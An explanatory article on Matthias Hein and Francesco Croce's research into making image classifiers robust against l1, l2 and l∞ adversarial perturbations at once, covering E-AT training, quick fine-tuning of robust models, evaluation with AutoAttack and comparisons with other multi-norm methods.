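# Matthias Hein on robustness to several threat models and fast fine-tuning of robust classifiers

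## Why robustness to one kind of attack is not enough

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its answer when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, because changes to a picture are easy to measure and often too faint to see. Matthias Hein, Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen, has worked on the problem for years. The university's page *Matthias Hein* lists his main interests as robust, safe and explainable learning systems and the theory behind them.

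A classifier that withstands one kind of alteration to its input can fail almost completely against another. Two of Hein's papers, both with Francesco Croce, start from this weakness. In *Adversarial robustness against multiple l_p-threat models at the price of one* (2021), Croce and Hein train or quickly fine-tune a single classifier to resist three kinds of alteration at once. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein look for network designs and training recipes that make classifiers robust on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and test those classifiers against attacks not used in training.

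The earlier paper has had two titles. The 2021 preprint's title includes the phrase "At the price of one". The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022 replaces that phrase with "via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers", which gives the fine-tuning more emphasis. The training scheme's name also changed, from "l1 + l∞-AT" to E-AT, for extreme norm adversarial training. The ImageNet paper appeared at NeurIPS, another large conference, in 2023.

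### Three ways to measure a small change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. To study such inputs one has to say what "slightly" means. A threat model does this: it is the set of changes an attacker may make. In nearly all of this literature it contains every perturbation δ whose size stays within a fixed limit, the radius ε. The size comes from a norm, and three norms matter here:

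$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change. All perturbations within the radius form a "ball" around the image, which is round only for the l2 norm.

CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs on which Croce and Hein ran most of their experiments, makes this concrete. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so 3,072 numbers, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein use these radii:

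- l∞: 8/255. The attacker may shift every one of the 3,072 values, but none by more than about 3% of its range.
- l2: 0.5. The attacker may move one value by half its range, or all of them by a little under 1%, or anything in between that has the same length.
- l1: 12. The attacker may flip twelve values completely, from 0 to 1 or back. (A value in the middle of the range can only move half as far, so there the same budget buys twenty-four changes.)

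The l∞ attack looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, and the l1 attack like a few specks of the wrong colour. The l2 attack looks like something in between.

None of these balls contains the other two, so there is no largest ball to train against that would cover all three. The table lists three perturbations, each of which exactly one of the three attackers may use.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | l∞ size (limit 0.031) | l2 size (limit 0.5) | l1 size (limit 12) | Allowed under |
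|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values shifted by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | l∞ only |
| Twelve values flipped completely | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l1 only |
| One value shifted by 0.1, the other 3,071 by 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 24.7 | l2 only |

In the first row, the l1 norm is 3,072 × 8/255, or 96.4, and the l2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. Croce and Hein state that in d dimensions, neither the l1 ball nor the l∞ ball contains the other if the l1 radius is strictly between the l∞ radius ε∞ and d × ε∞. On CIFAR-10 the upper limit is 96.38, far above the l1 radius of 12.

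### Training against an attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of training images, x_i is one of them, y_i is its correct class and δ_i is the perturbation applied to it. f_θ is the network with weights θ, and the loss L is large when the network's answer is wrong. Δ is the threat model, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

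Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then pulls it back into the ball if it has left. Croce and Hein typically take ten such steps on CIFAR-10. The network then learns from the perturbed images in place of the originals.

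Croce and Hein regard this as the only technique that has held up, apart from defences with a mathematical proof, which at the time worked only for rather simple networks. Many others seemed robust until someone tested them with stronger attacks. But the formula covers only perturbations in Δ. If Δ is the l∞ ball, the network never sees a picture with twelve flipped values during training, and nothing in the objective rewards it for classifying one correctly.

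### What a single-norm defence leaves open

Croce and Hein trained PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, from scratch against one norm at a time and then attacked it under all three. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within one threat model. Union accuracy counts only the images it classifies correctly under attack in all the threat models, so it can never exceed the lowest robust accuracy. The numbers are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

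| Trained against | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The l∞-trained network in the first row withstands the l∞ attack on 48.1% of the images and the l1 attack on 6.3%, which is also its union accuracy. A program that always answered "frog" would have a higher union accuracy. It would score 10% in every column, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and no attack could change the program's answer.

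The l∞-trained network does better against l2 attacks than against the l∞ attacks it trained on because an l2 radius of 0.5 is a milder threat than an l∞ radius of 8/255. Networks can therefore be compared safely within a column, but differences along a row depend as much on the choice of radii as on the network. The l2-trained network's union accuracy of 20.9% is lower than its accuracy against either l∞ or l1 attacks alone, because some images are misclassified only under the l∞ attack and others only under the l1 attack.

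Larger networks trained against l∞ attacks are still vulnerable to l1 attacks. The larger WideResNet-28-10, trained against l∞ in the same study, reached 52.0% robust accuracy in l∞ and 9.1% in l1. The most l∞-robust model that Croce and Hein could find when they began was a much bigger DeepMind network trained with extra data. It reached 65.6% in l∞ and 8.1% in l1. Years of progress on l∞ robustness had therefore brought almost no robustness to sparse changes.

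### How far to trust the numbers

All these robust accuracies come from attacks. If an attack finds no harmful perturbation, one may still exist, so each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A poor attack makes a weak defence look more robust than it is.

Hein has played a large part in building the tools that reduce this risk. Ordinary PGD needs a hand-chosen step size, and a poor choice spoils the attack. Croce and Hein's APGD adjusts the step size automatically during the attack. Their AutoAttack, from 2020, combines four attacks: APGD with two different loss functions, FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier. Square Attack matters because some defences make the gradients uninformative without making the network more robust. Hein co-authored the papers behind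 all four, and in 2021 he and Croce extended the set to the l1 norm. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models uniformly with AutoAttack, and Hein's group at the University of Tübingen helps maintain it. The leaderboard also shows that the field has worked more on l∞ robustness than on l2 robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard's l∞ ranking and only 20 from the l2 ranking.

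The same people thus wrote the defences and the test, but an outside check suggests that the test overestimates robustness only slightly. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared new combinations of attacks with AutoAttack in the l2 norm on 13 models. At their largest budget, the combinations lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. An error of that size cannot explain a gap of more than 40 points between l∞ and l1.

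Singh and colleagues mostly run the full AutoAttack, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Croce and Hein mostly use only the two versions of APGD, because they had to test very large networks three times each. They cite earlier results that this is accurate enough for models with plain adversarial training. The two attacks were strong enough to lower the union accuracy of a multi-norm model by Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter from the published 47.0% to 41.4%.

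Newer tests of published defences show a similar pattern to the ResNet-18 table. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a defence with l∞ training ranked first in l∞ but in the bottom half under the other norms. Another, trained on the union of l1, l2 and l∞, ranked near the top in l1 and in l0 (which counts how many values change) but only 15th in l∞. Ranks don't measure how many points separate the models, and the same study found that they can shift when the radius changes. Still, training for one norm seems to leave a model vulnerable under others, and training for several seems to make it somewhat less robust in a given norm than a model trained for that norm alone.

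Talluri reports a more striking loss of 23.5 points across ten RobustBench models when robustness is measured under the worst norm, which for l∞-trained networks is usually l1. A drop is believable, but its size is not very reliable because Talluri used different attacks for each norm and l∞ radii of up to 0.3, almost ten times the standard radius. The abstract also describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives 11.2 for that gap and uses 23.5 for the drop from l∞ robustness to worst-case robustness.

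### Hein's programme and the two motives

Hein's group at the University of Tübingen says its mission is to create "truly trustworthy machine learning techniques", meaning systems that are robust, recognise the limits of their domain, estimate their own uncertainty and can explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $300,000 over three years for Hein's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The grant almost certainly dates from the spring of 2021, because Open Philanthropy's July 2021 newsletter lists robustness funding for Tübingen among its announcements from April to June. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the funder in the ImageNet paper.

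Hein has since moved on to the broader question of how and why AI systems become less safe when they operate for long periods. He and Jonas Geiping now have a project on this in the Science of Trustworthy AI programme of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for working on several norms, one of which is safety. They argue that in a safety-critical system, neither a faint haze over an image nor a few specks on it should change the decision, so the classifier must be robust in all the norms at once. An attacker can choose the norm in which the classifier is weakest, so union accuracy is the most important measure. Singh and colleagues raise a related concern, that robust models usually remain vulnerable to attacks not used in their training, and hope their results will make modern networks "safer to deploy".

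A real attacker need not stay within any of the three balls, since a sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation of the picture may exceed all three limits. Hein seems to doubt that ordinary adversarial training will protect against such attacks. According to the abstract of a project he led from June 2021 to June 2024, *Auf dem Weg zu einer überall verlässlichen Klassifizierung* ("towards everywhere reliable classification"), robustness beyond the trained threat models seems possible only by going beyond the classical adversarial training framework. Both papers stay within that framework, so they are best read as attempts to see how much more robustness it can provide.

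The other reason is training time. Ten attack steps per batch mean ten extra forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as long as normal training. For the largest network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, Croce and Hein report about 6,100 seconds per epoch, which is one pass through the 50,000 small training images. Earlier methods for several norms took up to three times as long as this because they ran a separate attack for every norm. Anyone who had already trained an l∞-robust model also had to start over when a new threat came up. E-AT shortens training by using only two of the three norms, one per batch, and short fine-tuning of existing robust models avoids the need to start over.

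## Training on two norms to cover the third

E-AT saves time by never running an l2 attack. This preserves robustness only if a network that withstands l1 and l∞ attacks also withstands l2 attacks. The definitions alone don't guarantee this, so Croce and Hein rely on a theorem about linear classifiers and on experiments suggesting that deep networks behave similarly enough.

### The earlier methods and their cost

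All the earlier methods attack in all three norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two that run three complete attacks on every image, one per norm. The first, MAX, trains the network on whichever of the three perturbed images has the highest loss:

$$\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

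The second, AVG, replaces the outer maximum with a sum, so the network learns from all three perturbed images instead of discarding two. This matters most when the three losses are nearly equal, because picking the largest is then close to arbitrary. Either method takes about three times as much computation as training against one norm.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that each of these attacks searches only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation that can switch norms between steps. At every step it derives three candidate moves from the same gradient. The l∞ move shifts every value slightly according to the gradient's sign, the l2 move follows the gradient itself, and the l1 move changes only the few values with the largest gradients. MSD pulls each candidate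 back into its own ball, measures the loss at all three and continues from the one with the highest loss. Each candidate needs its own forward pass, but all three share one backward pass, so MSD takes roughly twice the computation needed for a single norm.

The option that requires the least compute is stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang introduced in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). For each batch, it picks one of the three norms at random and runs only the attack for that norm, so it takes no more compute than single-norm training.

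These methods also have different goals. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) distinguishes an attacker who picks the worst perturbation for each image from one who picks a norm at random. MAX trains against the first attacker, while AVG and SAT train against the second. Union accuracy measures robustness to the worst-case attacker, so AVG and SAT are at a disadvantage on that measure.

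### Why two norms can be enough

The theorem comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, who used it to train small networks with mathematical guarantees. Suppose that a classifier keeps its answer everywhere in the l1 ball and everywhere in the l∞ ball. If nothing else is known about the classifier, its answer is certain only in an l2 ball that fits inside the union of the two. In d dimensions the largest such ball has the radius

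$$r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

On CIFAR-10, with ε∞ = 8/255, ε1 = 12 and d = 3,072, the guaranteed l2 radius is about 0.218, less than half of the required 0.5. In the E-AT paper, Croce and Hein give an upper bound of 0.2188. The perturbation that sets the limit lies on the edge of both the l∞ and l1 balls. It changes one value by 8/255 and each of the others by about 0.004, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

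Linear classifiers have a much better guarantee. They add up the pixel values with fixed weights, so their decision boundary is flat. If two perturbations both leave the image on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does any weighted average of them, because it lies on the straight line between them. The classifier is therefore robust in the convex hull of the two balls, which is the set of all such averages.

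Only the l2 attacker may shift one value by 0.1 and the other 3,071 by 0.008. This perturbation is the midpoint between shifting all values by 0.016, which the l∞ attacker may do, and shifting that one value alone by 0.184, which the l1 attacker may do. A linear classifier that withstands both the l∞ and l1 attackers must therefore withstand this perturbation too.

The largest l2 ball inside the hull has the radius

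$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, which gives 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (The E-AT paper prints 0.6178, but its formula gives 0.614.) This is nearly three times the union radius and comfortably above 0.5.

Since α hardly matters here, the radius is almost exactly √(ε1ε∞), and a short calculation shows why. Let w be the classifier's weights and m its margin, the amount an attack must remove to change the decision. An l∞ attack can reduce the margin by at most ε∞·Σ|wᵢ| and an l1 attack by at most ε1·max|wᵢ|. If neither attack succeeds, both amounts are smaller than m. The sum of the squared weights is at most max|wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, so it is below m²/(ε1ε∞). An l2 attack of radius ε2 reduces the margin by at most ε2 times the square root of that sum, so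 it cannot succeed unless ε2 exceeds √(ε1ε∞).

The hull radius does not depend on the number of pixels, whereas the union radius shrinks as images get larger. Croce and Hein calculate that the hull radius is up to 3.8 times the union radius in 784 dimensions, and up to 5.3 times in 3,072.

### E-AT step by step

Croce and Hein propose dropping the l2 attack only when the hull radius exceeds the l2 radius in the threat model. Training then repeats the following steps for each batch:

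1. Choose between the l1 and the l∞ attack at random, with probabilities set by the network's recent errors.
2. Run the chosen attack on every image in the batch, using APGD.
3. Record the share of perturbed images that the network gets wrong, and update the running average for that norm.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The probability of choosing norm p in the first step is

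$$\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

where rerr is the running robust error, which starts afresh every epoch. The rule needs no extra attacks, because it takes the errors from batches that E-AT has attacked anyway. Its purpose is to spend more training on the norm in which the network is weaker, since that norm largely determines the union accuracy.

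A ResNet-18 trained only against l1 has a robust error of 78.0% in l∞ and 39.7% in l1 on test images. With these errors, the rule would use the l∞ attack for about two thirds of the batches. By the end of E-AT training from scratch, the test errors are 57% and 47%, so the l∞ share would be only about 55%.

The adaptive rule's measured gains are also small. When training from scratch, Croce and Hein got a union accuracy of 42.4% on ResNet-18 with both the adaptive rule and uniform sampling. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the adaptive rule reached 46.4% and uniform sampling 45.1%. In short fine-tuning runs, the rule added 0.7 points when the starting network was l1-robust and nothing when it was l∞-robust. The rule is useful, but most of E-AT's performance comes from training on the two extreme norms.

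### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, but those with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like a different linear function in each of many small regions. The theorem would apply exactly only if one such region contained both balls around an image. Croce and Hein don't claim this for large networks and treat the formula as a rule of thumb. The ResNet-18 in their comparison isn't piecewise linear, because it uses softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

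The step can fail in principle. Tramèr and Boneh describe an artificial data distribution on which a non-linear classifier can be robust in the union of an l1 and an l∞ ball, but no classifier can be robust to mixtures of the two kinds of perturbation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the step fails for real image classifiers.

Tramèr and Boneh tested their CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who combines scaled-down l1 and l∞ perturbations, which amounts to searching the convex hull. The networks were as robust to this attacker as to one who had to choose a single norm. This encouraging result is more valuable because it predates E-AT and comes from a different group.

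Croce and Hein also looked at which attacks MAX and MSD select during training. Both chose l∞ most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 almost never. This is what one would expect from the theorem, but it is weak evidence, because l2 attacks of radius 0.5 are fairly mild and might rarely be the strongest anyway.

In a better test, Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same l∞-robust ResNet-18 with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two radii stayed constant, and so did the hull radius, while the union radius rose from 0.13 to 0.44. The curves of l2 accuracy against perturbation size were similar for all of these networks, whereas l2 robustness should have differed widely if the union set the limit. Some of the similarity may come from the shared starting network, which already withstood l2 attacks on 59.8% of the images.

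The formula also indicates that E-AT should struggle on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. The usual radii there are 0.3 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1, and the hull radius, about 1.7, is smaller than the l2 radius. E-AT reached 56.4% accuracy against l2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which trains on them. SAT also had the better average union accuracy, 53.9% to 50.6%. E-AT's results varied more between runs, and its best run (54.4%) came close to SAT's best (55.3%).

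This result limits E-AT's use but doesn't contradict the geometry, since the shortfall appeared in the norm where the formula gives too small a radius. Croce and Hein overcame the shortfall by fine-tuning an l2-trained network with E-AT at radii of 0.33 and 14, for which the hull radius is 2.16. After five epochs, the average union accuracy was 56.2%. Training from scratch with the larger radii gave worse results, so enlarging the two balls doesn't fix the problem in general.

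### Accuracy and training time from scratch

Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all five methods for 80 epochs. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |
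| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |

E-AT does as well against l2 attacks as MAX and MSD, which train on them, and this is the best direct evidence for leaving l2 attacks out of training. Its union accuracy is 1.6 points below that of MAX, about twice the typical variation between runs. At these speeds, 80 epochs take about three and a half hours with E-AT and more than ten with MAX. E-AT's advantage is its speed, so MSD or MAX is preferable when there is time for longer training. Of those two, MSD looks better because it matches MAX in two thirds of the time.

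SAT is the main method to compare with E-AT, because it takes the same amount of compute to train. E-AT leads by 2.0 points here but by only 0.7 on WideResNet-28-10, where the union accuracies were 47.4% for MAX, 46.9% for MSD, 46.4% for E-AT and 45.7% for SAT. The comparison is not quite even, because Croce and Hein used APGD to train E-AT and SAT but ordinary PGD for the other three methods, with a separate attack for l1.

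The union accuracy is close to the l∞ accuracy in every row of the table, so the ranking probably depends on how much each method trains on l∞. SAT uses l∞ for a third of its batches and E-AT for roughly half, while MAX picks it for most images. This would also explain why E-AT does better than MAX in l1 and worse in l∞.

None of the five methods is as robust in l∞ or l1 as a network trained for that norm alone. Tramèr and Boneh explain this with a simple model in which an input has one strong feature that usually reveals the class and very many weak features, each slightly correlated with the class. A small l∞ attack can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, so an l∞-robust classifier should rely on the strong feature. An l1 attack can reverse the strong feature by concentrating the whole perturbation on it, so an l1-robust classifier should rely on the weak ones. They prove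 that, at suitable radii, no classifier in this model does better on average against the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. The trade-off was smaller in their experiments on real images, where training for several kinds of perturbation usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training for each alone.

### Attacks outside the three norms

Croce and Hein tested whether robustness in three norms carries over to other changes, using eight attacks on CIFAR-10 that none of the networks had been trained against. Three are sparse: one changes up to 18 pixels, one a 5 × 5 patch, and one a frame one pixel wide. The other five optimise fog, snow, a striped texture called Gabor noise, elastic distortion and JPEG compression to mislead the classifier. The worst-case column includes only images that the classifier still labels correctly under all eight attacks.

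| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| l∞ only | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| l2 only | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| l1 only | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Perceptual (PAT) | 33.9 | 8.0 |
| AVG | 38.0 | 10.9 |
| MSD | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| SAT | 38.9 | 13.8 |
| MAX | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 40.4 | 15.9 |

Every multi-norm method beats every single-norm one. The multi-norm methods also beat PAT, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues designed for this kind of transfer and which trains against changes measured by a model of human perception. PAT used a ResNet-50, while all the others used a WideResNet-28-10. On the 1,000 test images, E-AT leads MAX by six, too small a difference to be meaningful, but it leads the l1-trained network by 73.

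The transfer is still modest. The E-AT network misclassifies more than four in five images under at least one of the attacks, and E-AT is not the best method against each individual attack. Under fog it scores 34.8%, well below the 47.3% of the network trained without attacks. The absolute figures also depend on the attack strengths, which Croce and Hein chose so that the networks would differ.

### Full training in 2026

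In May 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues independently tested the two-norm scheme in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They draw either l1 or l∞ for each batch and compare optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, to see which works best. The three they compare are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately, and Muon, which evens out the update to each weight matrix so that no direction dominates.

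Their timings confirm that adding the second norm takes almost no extra time. With SGD on a WideResNet-34-20, 100 epochs took 51 hours 59 minutes with l1 and l∞ together and 51 hours 47 minutes with l∞ alone. The evidence on l2 is more mixed. On ResNet-18 with SGD, the two-norm network reached 64.9% accuracy against l2 attacks, less than a point below a network trained on l2. On WideResNet-34-20, the gap was 4.3 points with SGD and 8.9 with Muon. The two-norm WideResNets also had much lower clean accuracy, which probably explains part of the gap.

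The choice of optimiser mattered more for some architectures than for others. On ResNet-18, union accuracy was 40.4% with SGD, 39.3% with Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, the figures were 29.6%, 27.0% and 12.0%, in the same order. On WideResNet-34-20, Muon beat SGD by 39.2% to 36.5%, but only at its best checkpoint. By the end of training, its l1 accuracy had fallen from 47.7% to 11.1%, and its union accuracy had dropped to the same level. The scheme therefore appears to require monitoring accuracy on both norms and stopping training before either drops.

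Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, also start from the l1 and l∞ extremes, but their method needs more computation. They train one network for each of these two norms and connect the two by a curve in the space of network weights, so that every point on the curve is itself a network. They then use networks from different points as "experts" in a combined model, where a router sends each image to one expert. Resistance to l2 attacks was strongest at intermediate points on the curve, which fits the idea that l2 lies between the extremes. However, they use MSD on all three norms in training rather than relying on that idea.

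On CIFAR-100, they report a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD alone. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%. They don't compare their method with E-AT. Their CIFAR-100 training takes 150 epochs for each of the two starting networks and another 100 for the curve and the combined model.

The model's lead on CIFAR-100 may not be real. Zhang and Wang also tried an l∞ attack that steers the router towards the l1 expert, and accuracy fell to 14.6%. If that figure is for the whole model at the standard radius, union accuracy is at most 14.6%, and the model is no better than MSD. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.2%, which would still be ahead.

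Comparisons with other recent work require care because the radii and even the measures differ. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far for a variant of RAMP, a later multi-norm method. One of its two settings uses an l2 radius of 1.5 and the other uses an l∞ radius of 2/255, with the remaining radii as usual. The hull radii are 0.61 and 0.31 respectively, so the geometric argument does not justify leaving out l2 in either setting. *Generalist++* (2025) includes E-AT among its baselines but defines "union" as the average of l∞ and l2 accuracy, which ignores l1.

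## Fine-tuning a robust model for new threat models

E-AT reduces the computation per epoch, but 80 epochs of adversarial training still require a lot of it for a large network. Croce and Hein (2022) avoid most of this computation by taking a network that someone else has already made robust in one norm and training it further with E-AT for a very short time. They describe this method in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, the published version of the E-AT paper.

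On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lasts three epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better for the network, and drops by a factor of ten with each new epoch. Every attack takes ten APGD steps. If the original developers trained with extra images, Croce and Hein fill half of each batch from a pool of 500,000 additional images.

On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning is enough. The learning rate starts at 0.01 for most networks and drops by a factor of 10 after each third of the epoch. The l∞ attack takes 5 steps and the l1 attack takes 15, because good l1 perturbations are harder to find when every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. An epoch takes about 6 hours with l∞ attacks alone, 20 hours with l1 attacks alone and 13.5 hours with E-AT. E-AT therefore takes more than twice as long as l∞ training, and it saves time only compared with l1 training or with methods that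 run every attack.

### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives robust accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning. WideResNet-70-16 is the large DeepMind network, which comes in l∞-robust and l2-robust versions. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer, and ResNet-50 is a mid-sized convolutional network.

| Dataset and starting model | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
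| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, l∞-robust | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, l2-robust | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, l∞-robust | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l∞-robust | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l2-robust | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

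The l∞-robust WideResNet-70-16 gains 43.1 points of union accuracy in three epochs of fine-tuning, which take a little over eight hours. Its l∞ accuracy falls by 11.3 points, about a sixth of its original value. Clean accuracy drops only slightly, from 90.7% to the 89.6% that Jiang and Singh (2024) measured in *RAMP* after repeating the fine-tuning.

At the time, 51.2% was the highest union accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Croce and Hein knew of. Much of that accuracy comes from the network's size and the extra images. A WideResNet-34-20 without extra images reached 46.2% after the same fine-tuning, about the same as the smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch with E-AT.

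The ImageNet radii are 4/255 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. The hull radius for this pair of l1 and l∞ balls is almost exactly 2, so the geometric argument only just covers the l2 attacks, but it seems to hold up. The l∞-robust ResNet-50's accuracy against l2 attacks rose from 17.7% to 41.1%, although the fine-tuning included no l2 attacks. This is slightly higher than the 40.5% of a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained against l2 attacks with a larger radius of 3.

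XCiT-S loses more clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network, falling from 72.8% to 68.0%. Its union accuracy of 26.7% was the best of the ImageNet models, but an attacker who can choose the norm still defeats it on almost three quarters of the images. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier ImageNet model with reported robustness in several norms.

E-AT's advantage over SAT, which also trains on l2 attacks, is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. After one epoch of fine-tuning the l∞-robust ResNet-50, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 21.7% and SAT reached 19.4%. Starting from the l2-robust ResNet-50, they reached 23.1% and 21.1%. With so little training, batches are probably better used on attacks other than l2.

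### How much the starting model matters

Short fine-tuning works well only if the network is already robust to some type of attack. Croce and Hein applied the same E-AT fine-tuning to an l∞-robust ResNet-18 and to a standard one trained without adversarial examples. The figures are percentages from single runs on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs of E-AT | Clean, l∞-robust start | Union, l∞-robust start | Clean, standard start | Union, standard start |
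|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 7.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

After three epochs, the standard network has lost 27.8 points of clean accuracy and is still far less robust than the initially robust one. By 15 epochs, its union accuracy is only 3.2 points behind, but its clean accuracy is 8.6 points lower.

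For the l∞-robust network, most of the change happens at the start of fine-tuning. The differences in union accuracy between 5 and 15 epochs are too small to interpret, because repeated three-epoch runs vary by about 0.8 points around an average of 42.2%. Longer fine-tuning mainly improves clean accuracy, which ends up higher than before E-AT. On ImageNet, fine-tuning the l2-robust ResNet-50 for three epochs instead of one raised every measure, but only by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

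The type of robustness a model has before fine-tuning matters less than whether it is robust at all. Three epochs of E-AT gave ResNet-18 an average union accuracy over five runs of 42.2% when the initial model was l∞-robust, 40.3% when it was l1-robust and 39.4% when it was l2-robust. Even a ResNet-50 initially trained with PAT, the perceptual method, reached 42.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 43.4% for an initially l∞-robust ResNet-50.

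Croce and Hein attribute this to l∞ being the hardest of the three threat models on CIFAR-10, so a network that already resists it has the least left to learn. On ImageNet, l1 is the hardest at the chosen radii. The best ResNet-50 result there came from the l2-robust network, the only one with noticeable l1 robustness before fine-tuning. It beat the better of two l∞-robust networks by only half a point.

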